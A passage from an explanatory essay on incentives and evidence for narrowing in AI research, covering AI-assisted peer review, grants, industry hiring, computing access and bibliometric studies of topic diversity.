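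Hardt thinks rankings have become less reliable for language models. One model may score higher than another only because its training text included more material like the test. Training every model on the same practice material before testing can correct for this. Benchmarks that combine many tasks into one ranking are harder to fix, and adding a weak model to them can change the order of the top models.

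Lotfi and colleagues raise the further problem that people in safety research still disagree about what would count as an aligned or interpretable system, while the question of whether a photograph contains a bird has a definite answer. If a field adopts a benchmark before settling such definitions, it may make fast progress towards the wrong goal.

### When AI systems write and review papers

Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, examined 75,800 reviews from ICLR 2026, 21% of which a detector had labelled as AI-generated. Authors also use AI, so the same kind of system may help both to write a paper and to judge it.

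Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*, model how research and reviewing could change. Authors choose between *acceptance-oriented* research, designed to please reviewers, and *exploratory* research, which is less certain to win recognition. Reviewers either check papers carefully or rely on signs of merit that take little effort to assess. Authors and reviewers can be people or AI systems, and each group gradually shifts towards whichever strategy rewards its members more.

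In the main example, an acceptance is worth 1 to an author. An exploratory paper costs 0.2 to produce and an acceptance-oriented one costs 0.1. The author's expected gain is the chance of acceptance minus the cost:

| | Chance if review is careful | Gain if review is careful | Chance if review is superficial | Gain if review is superficial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory paper | 65% | 0.45 | 45% | 0.25 |
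| Acceptance-oriented paper | 45% | 0.35 | 65% | 0.55 |

Authors benefit more from acceptance-oriented work than from other work once more than a quarter of reviews are superficial. Acceptance-oriented papers add to reviewers' workload, which makes superficial reviewing more attractive, and reviewers benefit more from it than from careful reviewing once more than half of authors are writing such papers. The field therefore has two stable outcomes. Both habits die out if a tenth of authors and a tenth of reviewers have adopted them, and both take over if four-fifths of each have.

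The conference accepts 65 of every 100 submissions in both outcomes, so counting accepted papers would show no difference. But if an accepted exploratory paper has a scientific value of 1 and an acceptance-oriented one has a value of 0.6, the total value per 100 submissions is 65 in the first outcome and 39 in the second.

The worse outcome is hard to escape because neither authors nor reviewers gain by changing alone, as with methods that need a critical mass. In the example, independent careful reviews of more than three-quarters of submissions would be enough to escape it, as would a large enough reward for careful reviewing. The reward could be temporary if it lasted until each group's new habits had made the other's worthwhile.

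Liu and colleagues chose these numbers to illustrate the mechanism, not to describe a real conference. If acceptance-oriented papers had a value of 1.2, the same shift would be an improvement. Limited places also matter. When the conference can accept only 30 of every 100 submissions, about a quarter of authors stay with acceptance-oriented work even if almost all reviewing is careful.

The model is also about caution in general, and Ben could write a cautious paper about logical rules. It describes herding only if the signs of merit that superficial reviewers trust are easiest to produce with the leading method, and there is some evidence that they are. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) compared human reviews of 300 ICLR submissions with reviews by three language models. The language models' reviews listed too few comparisons with baselines as a fault more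 often than the human reviews did, and Ana can supply such comparisons far more easily than Ben. Liu and colleagues also cite a study of 139 Austrian grant proposals, in which human evaluators tended to choose the more novel proposals and GPT-4o did not.

AI assistance in reviewing seems to have had little effect on decisions so far. *Twice-Told Critiques* (Gusev, 2026) summarises a randomised trial at ICML 2026 that compared a ban on language models in reviewing with a rule that allowed limited use. Reviews were 5.5–7% longer when limited use was allowed, but scores and decisions hardly changed. The trial did not test reviews written entirely by AI.

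Gusev's own results suggest a less visible change, with reviews of the same paper raising more of the same problems. Gusev used a language model to list the problems in each review, then measured how much the lists for two reviews of the same paper overlapped. If one review raises five problems, another raises eight, and they share one, the overlap is one in five, or 20%. At ICLR, the average overlap rose from 12.0% for the 2026 conference to 21.3% for 2027. A third review added 5.5 new problems on average to those in the first two, down from 6.1.

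Overlap was highest between reviews that a detector flagged as AI-written. It also rose between unflagged reviews, from 10.8% to 14.5%, perhaps because some reviewers used AI without being detected. The detector also wrongly flags about 40% of human-written reviews that AI had only polished. If reviewers are becoming more alike, unusual papers may lose some of the protection that Cortes and Lawrence saw in reviewers making different mistakes, because a paper that one AI reviewer misjudges is likely to be misjudged by another.

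AI may also narrow the supply of ideas. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) took 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences. For each paper, they gave nine language models the titles and abstracts of four to eight earlier works it had built on and asked for a new idea. They then sorted the human and AI ideas by which of seven kinds of research gap each mainly addressed. 12% of the human ideas were mainly about connecting separate lines of work, compared with 47–64% of the AI ideas, depending on the model. On a scale where 1 means an even spread over the seven kinds of gap, the human ideas scored 0.93 and the models' ideas scored between 0.55 and 0.76.

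The models were instructed to look for gaps across the papers, which invites ideas that connect them and may explain part of this difference. The human ideas had also been through months of work and peer review, while each model answered once. Because people and models started from the same earlier works, the comparison can't show whether AI would steer researchers towards fashionable topics.

In a small pilot reported in *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026), one model suggested a research direction to each of 24 AI researchers, and four of them received suggestions that closely resembled someone else's. In a study of product ideas, *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) found that those from GPT-4 were more alike than those from people. If thousands of researchers ask the same model, even good suggestions may lead many of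 them to work on the same thing.

Narrow ideas would spread faster if AI reviewers preferred papers written by AI, but the evidence for such a preference is conflicting. *LLM-REVal* (2025) found one, though when people judged 15 of the most lopsided pairs of papers, they more often chose the human-written one. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) found that AI-written reviews were more favourable to all papers, and not especially to those written with AI help.

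AI could also help Ben, by writing the software his method lacks and tuning it until a fair comparison is possible, but it may help Ana more. Spelda and Stritecky (2026) argue in *How Artificial Intelligence Steers the Course of Science* that AI research assistants improve most in areas where scientists have built benchmarks to test them, and that this could push science towards a monoculture. They suggest choosing new benchmarks on which a model's score is hard to predict from its scores on existing ones.

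## How do funding, hiring and computing power steer what gets studied?

An accepted paper leads to grants, jobs and computing time, and the people who allocate these have their own preferences. Suppose Ana, who works on language models, and Ben, who works on logical rules, each finish a PhD with one accepted paper. Ben might switch to language models for the reward of a grant or job, or because a shortage of machines suited to his own work constrains him. These two influences are often hard to separate in the evidence, because the employers who pay best also own the most machines.

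### Grants

The most careful studies of how grants affect research come from medicine. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, 2016) ran an experiment inside a real competition at a US medical school for short research proposals on hormone-related disease. They randomly assigned 15 of the 150 proposals to each of 142 researchers, who scored each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written it. To measure novelty, a librarian tagged the proposals with standard keywords, and the team calculated the share of each proposal's keyword pairs that had never appeared together in an earlier paper.

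The most novel proposals scored an estimated 2.7 points lower than the least novel, a gap about as large as the standard deviation of all the scores. Most of the penalty fell on the most novel fifth. Among the least novel proposals, a little more novelty raised the score.

Boudreau and colleagues assigned reviewers at random, which prevented sympathetic reviewers from choosing the proposals they liked, but they couldn't randomly vary how novel each proposal was. They therefore had to adjust for each proposal's topic and length and the applicant's record, which they could do for only 689 of the 2,130 scores. They could not rule out that the most novel proposals really were weaker. In the Austrian study that Liu and colleagues cite, the human evaluators leaned towards novelty. A general prejudice against very new ideas is plausible, but these results don't establish it.

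The experiment gives firmer evidence about expertise, because the random assignment varied how close each reviewer's own research was to a proposal. The closest reviewers scored proposals about a point lower than the most distant ones did. Boudreau and colleagues think experts notice more of a proposal's faults. If reviewers of AI proposals behave the same way, specialists in language models will be harder on Ana than on Ben. But this competition hid the applicants' names. Boudreau and colleagues mention a study of committees at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of US medical research, where members know who is applying. That study found a bias in favour of researchers close to the committee.

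Researchers abandon between a third and a half of the projects that funders turn down, according to one estimate that Boudreau and colleagues cite. But some persist against reviewers' advice. In 1980, NIH reviewers liked two of the three projects in Mario Capecchi's grant application and told him to drop the third, a way of altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. Capecchi put almost all his effort into the third project, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel prize for the work that resulted. He later said that if it had failed, his funding would have ended abruptly.

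In *Incentives and Creativity* (2009), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso tell this story and ask what happens when a funder encourages such gambles. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private non-profit, typically funds scientists for five years, lets them change projects, and is lenient at the first review. A standard NIH grant lasts three to five years and pays for a specified project. Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 scientists whom Hughes appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of early-career prizes, who still had to find grants, mostly from the NIH.

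After adjusting for differences between the groups, they estimated that a Hughes appointment led to 39% more papers and nearly twice as many papers among the most-cited 1%. The gap appeared only four or five years after the appointment, when a three-year grant would already have ended. The Hughes scientists also changed topics more than the prize winners did, with about 10% less overlap between the keywords on their earlier and later papers.

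Hughes scientists also published 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had published before. Because they published 39% more papers overall, we would expect about that increase even if they took no more risks, though Azoulay and colleagues take it as a sign of risk-taking. The change in keywords is better evidence of exploration, but it doesn't prove that the funding rules caused the exploration, because Hughes chose its scientists for their promise and gave them more money as well as more freedom. Per dollar, they published no more than NIH grantees.

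A funder can also offer money for a particular topic. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used NIH calls for proposals to estimate how much it costs to change what scientists work on, and found that even a small shift takes a substantial amount of money. According to the American Economic Association's account of the study, scientists respond much more readily to calls close to their existing work. This is more direct evidence than the other two studies provide that funding changes what scientists study, and it suggests that the effect is small.

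A new fund for logical AI would therefore do more to help Ben continue his research than to draw Ana away from language models. If that is typical, funders steer a field mainly by deciding who can continue working in it, a selection effect that surveys of current researchers miss. AI researchers may be easier to draw to new topics than biologists, though, because much of their equipment is software. All three studies are about medical research, and none measures how AI researchers would respond.

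### Jobs

Companies have become the main employers of AI researchers. beSpacific's *Risk of ‘Industrial Capture’ Looms Over AI Revolution* cites figures published in 2023 by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson, which show that the share of AI PhDs going to work for companies rose from 21% in 2004 to almost 70% in 2020. The number of AI professors companies hired away from universities had risen eightfold since 2006.

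According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, industry's share of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada fell from a peak of 77% in 2022 to 65% in 2024. The number going into industry rose slightly, from 280 to 288, while the number going into academia rose from 79 to 145. Stanford HAI says that this challenges the idea of a "brain drain", though a count of new graduates doesn't measure whether universities are keeping their established researchers.

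Universities can't match industry pay. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked publications to US Census records for 42,000 AI researchers. According to a Becker Friedman Institute summary, earnings among the top 1% in industry rose from $595,000 in 2001 to $1.94 million (in 2015 dollars), while the top academic salaries rose from $301,000 to $392,000. Researchers who left academia for good earned 63% more than similar people who moved between academic jobs.

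*The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) examines what these employers reward. It follows about 18,000 people who first submitted to ICLR between 2017 and 2020. Because ICLR publishes the papers it rejects, along with their reviews, the study could compare accepted authors with rejected ones who had similar review scores and careers. Reviewing committees disagree about so many papers that the difference between the two groups is often luck.

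Acceptance at a conference devoted mostly to deep learning raised an author's chance of moving to one of six large technology companies by about 3 percentage points after a year, and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the two years after that. The effect was largest for students and postdocs. This is good evidence that companies reward success at the conference, but it doesn't show that the reward changes anyone's research topic, because everyone in the comparison had already chosen to submit there.

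The evidence on university departments is harder to interpret. In a larger sample of 150,000 computer scientists, Miserocchi and colleagues found that AI papers predict an academic job less well than papers in other areas of computer science. Hiring committees may value AI papers less, or people with AI papers may get better offers from companies. Acceptance at ICLR did help female students get tenure-track posts (those that can lead to a permanent job), but it had no such effect for male students, who moved to the large companies instead. The "other areas" are fields such as databases and security, so the comparison is little help in predicting how a department would choose between Ana and Ben, who both work on AI.

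*I, Google* (Yue, 2023) comes closest to testing whether an employer changes an AI researcher's topics. Yue found 3,965 researchers who held company and university posts at the same time, and compared the papers each person wrote with their company team and their university team. Company involvement made a paper more likely to be about language processing or engineering, and less likely to be about problems in medicine, biochemistry or physics.

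Each researcher is compared with themselves, so the difference can't arise merely because companies hire people with different interests. But someone with two jobs may save language projects for the company and take medical ones to the university. The company also supplies data, engineers and computers, so a change of topic could reflect what is possible there as much as what the employer wants.

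Hiring by technology companies can shift published research toward AI even if nobody's interests change. Miserocchi and colleagues estimate that five years after joining a large technology company, researchers publish 46% fewer AI papers and 65% fewer papers in other areas of computer science than those who took tenure-track jobs. Suppose a researcher would have published ten of each at a university. At the company, the same person would publish about five AI papers and three or four others, so AI's share of their published work would rise from 50% to about 61%. Some of the unpublished research may still be done in private. Akcigit and colleagues also found that people who left academia published far fewer papers, but produced more than six times as many patents.

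*The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* reports that the researchers most likely to leave for industry are young, highly cited and from leading institutions, and that their work tends to be less novel afterwards. This correlation doesn't show that moving to industry makes their work less novel. Researchers might move just after their most original work, when companies are most eager to hire them, and their later work might have been less novel even if they had stayed.

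### Computing power

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, coined the term *hardware lottery* in 2020 for cases in which an idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. Deep learning benefited in this way from graphics processors, which can do many calculations at once. They would do little for Ben, whose program spends much of its time deciding which rule to try next. Each decision depends on the one before, so most of the processor would sit idle. Ben's approach falls further behind as manufacturers design more chips specifically for neural networks.

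A research approach can struggle even when suitable hardware exists. Neuromorphic computing uses chips whose physical structure imitates nerve cells, and it can need far less power than today's networks. Jensen, Danks and colleagues (2025) write in *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research* that more of these chips are now on sale, but that the area still has too few researchers to have developed standard methods and benchmarks. It also draws on physics, neuroscience and several other subjects, which can put off people early in their careers. The hardware lottery also isn't pure luck, because manufacturers build chips for methods that have customers, and deep learning has customers because it works.

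Access to hardware now differs greatly between companies and universities. Stanford HAI uses a list of notable AI models compiled by the research group Epoch AI. Of the 95 models listed for 2025, companies produced 87 on their own, universities produced one, and the two collaborated on five. Epoch AI chooses models partly for record performance, so the list favours big budgets and isn't a census of AI research, but it does show who can build record-setting systems. Developers released 80 of the 95 models without the training code, which makes it hard for outsiders to repeat the work or try a variation.

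Thompson told MIT Sloan that academics are being priced out of deep learning. Ahmed said that many of the researchers his team spoke to had abandoned lines of research because they lacked the computing power or engineers to compete with industry. Researchers' own reasons for changing topic are evidence that a count of models can't provide, but Ahmed doesn't say in the quotation how many researchers changed topic or what they did next.

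A shortage of computing power could make a field broader or narrower. Universities that can't afford to train large language models have a reason to look for cheaper research, which might include alternatives to deep learning. But the cheapest project is often to download a company's model and study or adapt it, as Ana does, which keeps academics within the leading paradigm even though they can't afford to advance it.

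A small budget can also make an alternative look worse than it is. Suppose method A scores 50 on a benchmark with a university group's budget and gains 10 points with each tenfold increase in computing power. Method B, the alternative, scores 40 with the same budget but gains 15 points with each tenfold increase.

| Computing power | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| University budget | 50 | 40 |
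| 10 times as much | 60 | 55 |
| 100 times as much | 70 | 70 |
| 1,000 times as much | 80 | 85 |

The university group would sensibly drop B. A company could afford to test whether B wins at the largest scale, but it has less reason to do so if it has already built its products on A. B might also stop improving at ten times the budget, and nobody will know until someone pays for the test.

Governments can give academics access to computing power. The Becker Friedman Institute's summary suggests that public computing could matter as much as traditional research subsidies, and the United States has run a pilot scheme, the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, since 2024. If academics used the extra capacity to try unpopular methods, that would show that cost had been holding some of them back. But a public cluster of graphics processors suits deep learning much better than some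 other methods, so it could also draw more people into deep learning.

### When money adds variety

Rich institutions also fund alternatives to the dominant approach. Jensen and colleagues say that US federal funding supported alternative approaches to AI long before anyone could see that one of them would become dominant. They want funders to do this again, and they describe six candidates, including neuromorphic chips, robots that learn from physical experience, and hybrids of neural networks and logical reasoning that might suit Ben. They were writing for a body that represents computing researchers, who would benefit from such funding, and they use the history to support their case without measuring how much the money achieved.

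A company's resources can also help develop an idea that others have left undeveloped. Yue gives the example of *distillation*, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. Researchers at Cornell developed it in 2006. Almost a decade later, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues at Google extended it to neural networks and used the company's data and computers to show that it worked at scale. Their paper was rejected by the conference they had chosen, but it went on to receive more than 14,000 citations. More generally, Yue estimates that company involvement makes a researcher's paper 54% more likely to be among the most-cited 5%. But Google had a use for distillation because it wanted models small enough to run on phones, and an idea without such a use would have been less likely to get this support.

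Investors have more reason to back unusual approaches than reviewers or hiring committees, who gain little when a long shot succeeds. An investor who owns part of twenty companies can lose money on nineteen and still do well. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, left Meta in late 2025 to found a company that develops *world models*, which learn to predict how the physical world behaves. He has long argued that language models alone will not lead to human-level intelligence. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, left Google DeepMind to found a company whose systems are meant to learn mainly from their own trial and error rather than from human-written text.

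Both companies are pursuing alternatives to scaling language models, but they remain within deep learning because their systems still use neural networks. Their founders were also famous before they asked for money. LeCun and Silver could act on an unpopular conviction because investors already trusted their judgment. A new PhD like Ben would find it much harder to raise money for work on logical rules.

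## Has AI research become narrower?

If conferences, funders and employers all favour the leading approach, the topics of AI papers should have become less varied. Several teams have looked for this narrowing in large collections of papers. They disagree about the first years of deep learning, but none of the larger studies finds that the variety of AI topics has kept growing since about 2017. Computer science as a whole has meanwhile shifted strongly towards AI. It is harder to tell whether AI itself has narrowed, partly because the answer depends on the measure of variety.

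### Measuring thematic diversity

A body of research can be diverse in three ways. *Variety* is the number of topics it covers, *balance* is how evenly the papers divide among them, and *disparity* is how much the topics differ. A field with ten equally popular kinds of neural network has good balance but little disparity.

The *Rao-Stirling index* combines balance and disparity:

D = Σ pᵢ pⱼ dᵢⱼ

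Here pᵢ is the share of papers on topic i, and dᵢⱼ is the distance between topics i and j, from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common). The sum covers every pair of different topics, counted in both orders. D is the average distance between the topics of two papers picked at random.

Suppose a field has three topics: language models, image recognition and logical rules. The first two both rely on neural networks, so the distance between them is only 0.2. Logical rules are 0.8 from language models and 0.9 from image recognition. With shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, the index is 2 × (0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.33. Other shares give different results:

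| Language models | Image recognition | Logical rules | Chance that two papers share a topic | Rao-Stirling index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 20% | 38% | 0.33 |
| 50% | 20% | 30% | 38% | 0.39 |
| 60% | 38% | 2% | 50% | 0.12 |

The fields in the first two rows are equally balanced, but the second has a higher index because more of its papers are on the most distant topic. In the third row, logical rules have almost disappeared and the index has fallen sharply. The economist Martin Weitzman devised a measure that would be the same in all three rows, because it depends only on the distances between topics, not on how many papers each has. It is useful for checking whether an approach survives at all.

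### Topics within AI

Klinger and colleagues used all three kinds of measure. They picked out the AI papers from 1.84 million arXiv papers posted up to August 2020, about 100,000 by the OECD essay's count. An algorithm sorted the words of the abstracts into more than 550 topics, and topics that often appeared in the same papers counted as close. Balance and the Rao-Stirling index rose strongly after 2012, then stayed flat from 2017. Weitzman's measure rose earlier and more smoothly. The general pattern held when they widened the definition of AI, changed the sorting algorithm, or drew the same number of papers from each year. In some of these versions, diversity fell a little at the end.

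The main result of their paper, revised in 2022, is a plateau in diversity, despite the word "narrowing" in its title. By these measures, AI research was still more diverse in 2020 than when deep learning took off. Some of the earlier rise may reflect changes in researchers' posting habits, because 94% of the AI papers in the collection appeared after 2012. If computer vision researchers, for example, started posting their papers on arXiv, the collection would have become more varied even if their work had not changed.

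Thematic diversity can also rise while a field converges on one method. For example, applying deep learning to medical scans and to legal documents produces research on different topics with the same method. Klinger and colleagues found that topics linked to vision and language became more prominent, while those linked to logic and other symbolic techniques became less so. The plateau in thematic diversity is therefore compatible with deep learning displacing other methods.

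Zhou, Pan and Ke (2026) reached a different conclusion about the timing in *The AI research space shapes country academic performance*. They sorted 494,311 papers published in AI journals and conferences between 1990 and 2021 into 150 topics. The Gini coefficient of the topics' shares fell until about 2012 and then rose, so balance worsened in the years when Klinger and colleagues found it improving. Both teams measured balance, so the choice of measure can't explain the disagreement. The choice of papers might explain it, since arXiv's early AI collection was small and many older AI topics appeared mainly in journals. Neither study finds diversity growing in the years just after 2017.

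Du, Huang and colleagues (2026) make the clearest claim to the contrary in *Paper Espresso*, concluding that AI research is "broadening, not converging". They analysed 13,388 papers from May 2023 to April 2026, using topic labels written by a language model. Shannon entropy, their measure of how evenly papers were spread across topics, stayed around 7.9 bits, equivalent to about 240 equally common topics. Steady entropy is better evidence of stability than of broadening, though it counts against a sharp recent narrowing.

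The papers are also an unusual sample, since users of the AI platform Hugging Face chose them as notable and they make up only 2–3% of arXiv's submissions. The language model could create a new label for each paper, so "VLMs" and "Vision-Language Models" counted as different topics. After Du and colleagues merged such labels, five topics covered 56% of the papers, with large language models first and vision-language models second.

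Their data also include an example of convergence that a count of topics would miss. By early 2025, about 65% of papers on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions, mentioned a single training technique, GRPO. The topic can keep a steady share of the field while the researchers within it rush to the same method.

### Companies and elite universities

Klinger and colleagues also compared papers with company authors to papers without them. In random samples of 1,000 papers from each group, the company papers were less diverse on every version of every measure. Companies concentrated on subjects such as advertising, product recommendations and the hardware behind deep learning, while universities did relatively more work on health, law and ethics.

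This shows that company research is narrower as a whole, but that could be because companies do similar research, even if each is as broad as a university of similar size. To compare individual organisations, Klinger and colleagues measured the diversity of AI research in 2018, 2019 and 2020 at 188 organisations that had published at least 75 AI papers. They adjusted for the number of papers and estimated the difference in diversity between companies and other organisations in 18 ways.

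The results are weak. A *t-value* is an estimate divided by its standard error, and researchers usually want it to be at least about 2 in either direction before they rule out chance. Only five of the 18 t-values met that threshold, and nine were smaller than 1. The published table marks all 18 differences as statistically significant, which doesn't match the t-values printed beneath them. Half of the estimates also adjust for each organisation's typical diversity. No university became a company during those three years, so this adjustment leaves hardly any information about the effect of being a company. The OECD essay's claim that companies remain narrower than universities after such adjustments is stronger than these figures justify.

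Diversity within organisations tended to rise from year to year, though most of the increases were too small to rule out chance. Such a rise can happen without changing the diversity of the field. For example, if one laboratory studies only images and another only language, and each then divides its time equally between the two, both become more diverse while the field's overall mix stays the same.

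MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon did some of the narrowest AI research for their size, as did Google and Microsoft, although the estimates for individual organisations are very uncertain. The four universities were also among those that collaborated most often with companies. They may have taken on companies' interests, or companies may have sought out universities that already shared them.

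Narrow research by companies could affect the whole field if others follow it. Companies took part in about a fifth of AI papers in 2020, but their papers received roughly twice as many citations as others, even after Klinger and colleagues adjusted for topic. Citations are an imperfect sign of influence, and the study did not test whether researchers who cited company papers then narrowed their own work.

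Houssard (2025), in *Towards Industrial Convergence*, studied papers with published code in four areas of AI. Papers with at least one industry author covered fewer topics than equal-sized samples of purely academic papers, and combined their topics in more conventional ways. Papers by mixed teams resembled those by companies alone. But industry's software was more varied, with a Gini coefficient for the 20 most common programming languages of about 0.64, compared with about 0.77 for academic projects. Houssard suggests that academics write simpler code because they have less computing power and treat the code as a supplement to the paper.

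### Computer science as a whole

In the largest study, *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026), Lu, Bao and colleagues analysed 7.18 million papers from across computer science, published between 1990 and 2025. They took ten keywords from each abstract, favouring words that were prominent there but rare in other papers from the same year. They then used the Gini coefficient to measure how unequally the papers were distributed over the keywords. It stayed near 0.26 until 2017, when researchers at Google introduced the Transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models. By 2025 it had risen to 0.33. The coefficient for citations also rose, from 0.60 to a peak of 0.69, then fell slightly.

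AI's share of computer science papers grew from 40% to more than 55% between 2017 and 2025. This growth could raise the keyword coefficient even if AI has not narrowed. Suppose AI and the rest of computer science each produce half of the papers, and each has five equally popular keywords, so the Gini coefficient is 0. If AI grows to 70% of the papers, the coefficient rises to 0.2, although each part is as varied as before. Lu and colleagues therefore provide better evidence that computer science has concentrated on AI than that AI has concentrated on deep learning. Their AI category also includes evolutionary algorithms, fuzzy logic and logical reasoning, so Ben's system of logical rules would count towards AI's growth.

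Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, found a similar trend without sorting papers into topics. They picked pairs of papers at random and measured how different their words and technical terms were, a measure conceptually similar to the Rao-Stirling index. In computer science, the average difference fell almost linearly from 2015 to 2025, while in mathematics and physics it hardly changed. The decline began before the Transformer and slowed slightly after 2021, so it does not fit well with a sudden break in 2017.

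Some of the decline may come from how computer scientists lay out their papers. The share of papers with the same sequence of seven standard sections, from abstract to references, rose from 1% to 19%. Bekkerman and colleagues found that much of an apparent loss of diversity in biomedical research disappeared when they removed 105 stock terms, such as those about licences and authors' contributions. They didn't make the same correction for computer science, but they examined the field's most common terms and concluded that it was converging on deep learning and generative AI.

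Lu and colleagues also followed 3.7 million authors. They labelled each author's year as AI, systems or theory, according to where most of that year's papers belonged, and counted 918,862 changes of label. Of these, 54% were switches into AI. That share is less striking given that there were only three labels, but it does show a net movement into AI. At most 46% of the changes were out of AI, so switches in outnumbered switches out by at least 70,000. Not every change of label is a change of career, however. A systems researcher whose only paper in a year used a neural network to find faults in computer networks could count as having moved to AI.

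The estimated probability of moving into AI peaks 31.8 years after a researcher's first publication, when most people are near the end of their careers. The paper nevertheless describes those who moved as mid-career. Researchers that senior seldom need a job or tenure, so pressure from hiring committees probably isn't why they move, although grants and citations may still attract them. Hiring pressure could affect young researchers more without appearing in these figures, because a student who chooses AI from the start doesn't move into it from another field.

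Reviewers have also become less sure of their judgments. In 73,089 reviews for 45 conferences and workshops, their average confidence fell from 3.9 in 2017 to 2.9 in 2025, on a five-point scale. Lu and colleagues suggest that newcomers are joining the pool of reviewers and that more papers fall outside reviewers' expertise. The decline is a sign of strain but weak evidence of narrowing, because reviewers should find the average paper more familiar if everyone were working on the same thing. The mix of conferences also changed. ICLR supplied the reviews from the early years, and most of the others joined in 2023 or 2024.

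### Are breakthroughs using up new ideas?

Lu and colleagues argue that a breakthrough first produces a burst of new ideas, then draws in so many researchers that the field loses the variety of ideas that could be combined into the next breakthrough.

To test this, they treat each noun in a title or abstract as an idea. A noun qualifies in a given year if it appears in at least ten papers that year and at least ten the next. It is new the first time it qualifies and dead after three years in a row without qualifying, though it can come back. The number of active ideas is the number that have ever qualified minus those currently dead.

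The share of new ideas rose sharply after 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet greatly reduced errors in image recognition, and again after the Transformer in 2017. Each time it later declined. Lu and colleagues then fitted a curve to the number of active ideas in three separate periods: before 2012, from 2012 to 2017, and after 2017. It is the S-shaped curve that ecologists use for a population growing towards the limit its environment can support:

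L(t) = n₀ + K/(1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

The number of ideas starts near n₀ and approaches a ceiling of n₀ + K. The value of r sets the speed of growth, which is fastest in year t₀. From a later year, the model lets the total shrink by a fixed proportion each year. The ceiling rose with each breakthrough, but the number of ideas then fell below it, modestly after AlexNet and severely after the Transformer. Lu and colleagues also see the start of a decline in the era of large language models, though they think it is too early to be sure.

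The fit is less impressive than it looks because the model has six adjustable numbers in each period, and the middle period contains only about six yearly counts. A curve that flexible can pass close to almost any six points.

A noun must also appear in at least ten papers the following year, but the collection ends in December 2025, so no noun from 2025 can pass this test. Any papers missing from 2025 also make it harder for nouns from 2024 to pass. Unless the analysis corrects for this, the latest curve would bend downwards even if new ideas were arriving as fast as before.

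Nouns are also rough stand-ins for ideas. The Transformer's central mechanism is called "attention", a word that computer scientists had used in abstracts for decades, so this measure can't count it as new. The name of a new product can count as a new idea if enough papers mention it. Lu and colleagues got similar results with phrases instead of single nouns. Using phrases helps with ambiguous words, but a phrase can still fall out of use while people continue the same work under another name.

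They found similar waves in structural biology, after improvements in cryo-electron microscopy, which produces images of frozen molecules, and after AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein shapes. The pattern is therefore less likely to be peculiar to AI or to company-led research. This doesn't show that the waves exhaust a field's ideas, since another rise in new nouns began in 2024. That rise has no established explanation.

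Comparing whole passages avoids some of the problems with single words. Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *More of the same?*, examined more than 26,000 papers from eight fields. They compared papers from each field and year with 3,000 papers from the previous five years, so the growth of the literature could not create extra matches. The average share of a paper's text that closely resembled recent work rose from about 0.43% in 2015–2020 to 1.34% in 2025. The share roughly tripled in machine learning, but it rose in all eight fields, including astrophysics and psychology, so a rush to deep learning is unlikely to be the main cause.

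A more likely contributor is that many researchers now write with the help of language models. Bekkerman and colleagues found 796 words that became markedly more common after 2022, with the largest changes in computer science. Recent papers may therefore look more alike even if their ideas differ. Doron-Arad and Mossel tried to check this by asking a language model which pairs of matching passages made essentially the same scientific point. It identified 139 such pairs in 2025, compared with about 26 a year between 2015 and 2020. Two papers can share a point in one passage and still make different main contributions, so this is modest evidence that ideas are converging along with the wording.

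### Could a rule about reviewing narrow a field?

Several AI conferences, including ICLR and ICML, now ask authors who submit more papers to do more reviewing, in order to share the work fairly. Lu and colleagues used a simulation to show that this rule could also narrow the range of papers conferences accept.

The simulation contains 100 scientists, each with a position on a two-dimensional map of topics. Five prolific scientists each submit about 20 papers per round, and the other 95 submit about two each. Each paper gets three reviewers, and scientists whose tastes are close to its topic are more likely to be chosen. The reviewing rule also favors scientists who have submitted many papers. If topic didn't affect who was chosen, the five prolific scientists would do about 5% of the reviewing without the rule, 31% with a moderate version and 34% with a strong one. They submit about 34% of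 the papers, so even the strong version only raises their share of the reviewing to match their share of the submissions.

In the simulation, a paper loses 1.5 points if its topic is one unit away from the reviewer's taste, and 6 points if it is two units away. It also loses 0.2 points if its topic is one unit away from its author's expertise, to represent lower quality. The top quarter of papers are accepted, and the authors' interests then shift towards the topics of their papers, especially the accepted ones. Over 120 rounds, a stronger reviewing rule made the accepted papers cluster more tightly around the tastes of the five prolific researchers.

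The simulation's result depends heavily on two assumptions. First, authors in the simulation rarely stray more than 0.3 units from their expertise and lose less than 0.02 points by doing so, so quality has almost no effect on which papers are accepted. Second, the five prolific authors start with nearly identical interests, while everyone else's are spread widely. If the five had equally varied interests, giving them more reviews would not obviously favour any one part of the map. Lu and colleagues set the numbers by hand and present the model as an illustration of what could happen, not as a forecast. They did not try to measure the real rule's effect, because conferences adopted it just as language models were transforming the field.

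### Why paper counts can't separate conviction from reward

An approach's share of a field can fall even as more people work on it. Suppose 20 of a field's 100 researchers work on logical rules. If the field grows to 400 researchers and that share halves to 10%, 40 people work on logical rules, and the approach may be stronger than before. Klinger and colleagues acknowledge that measures based on shares may understate the range of ideas that a growing community explores.

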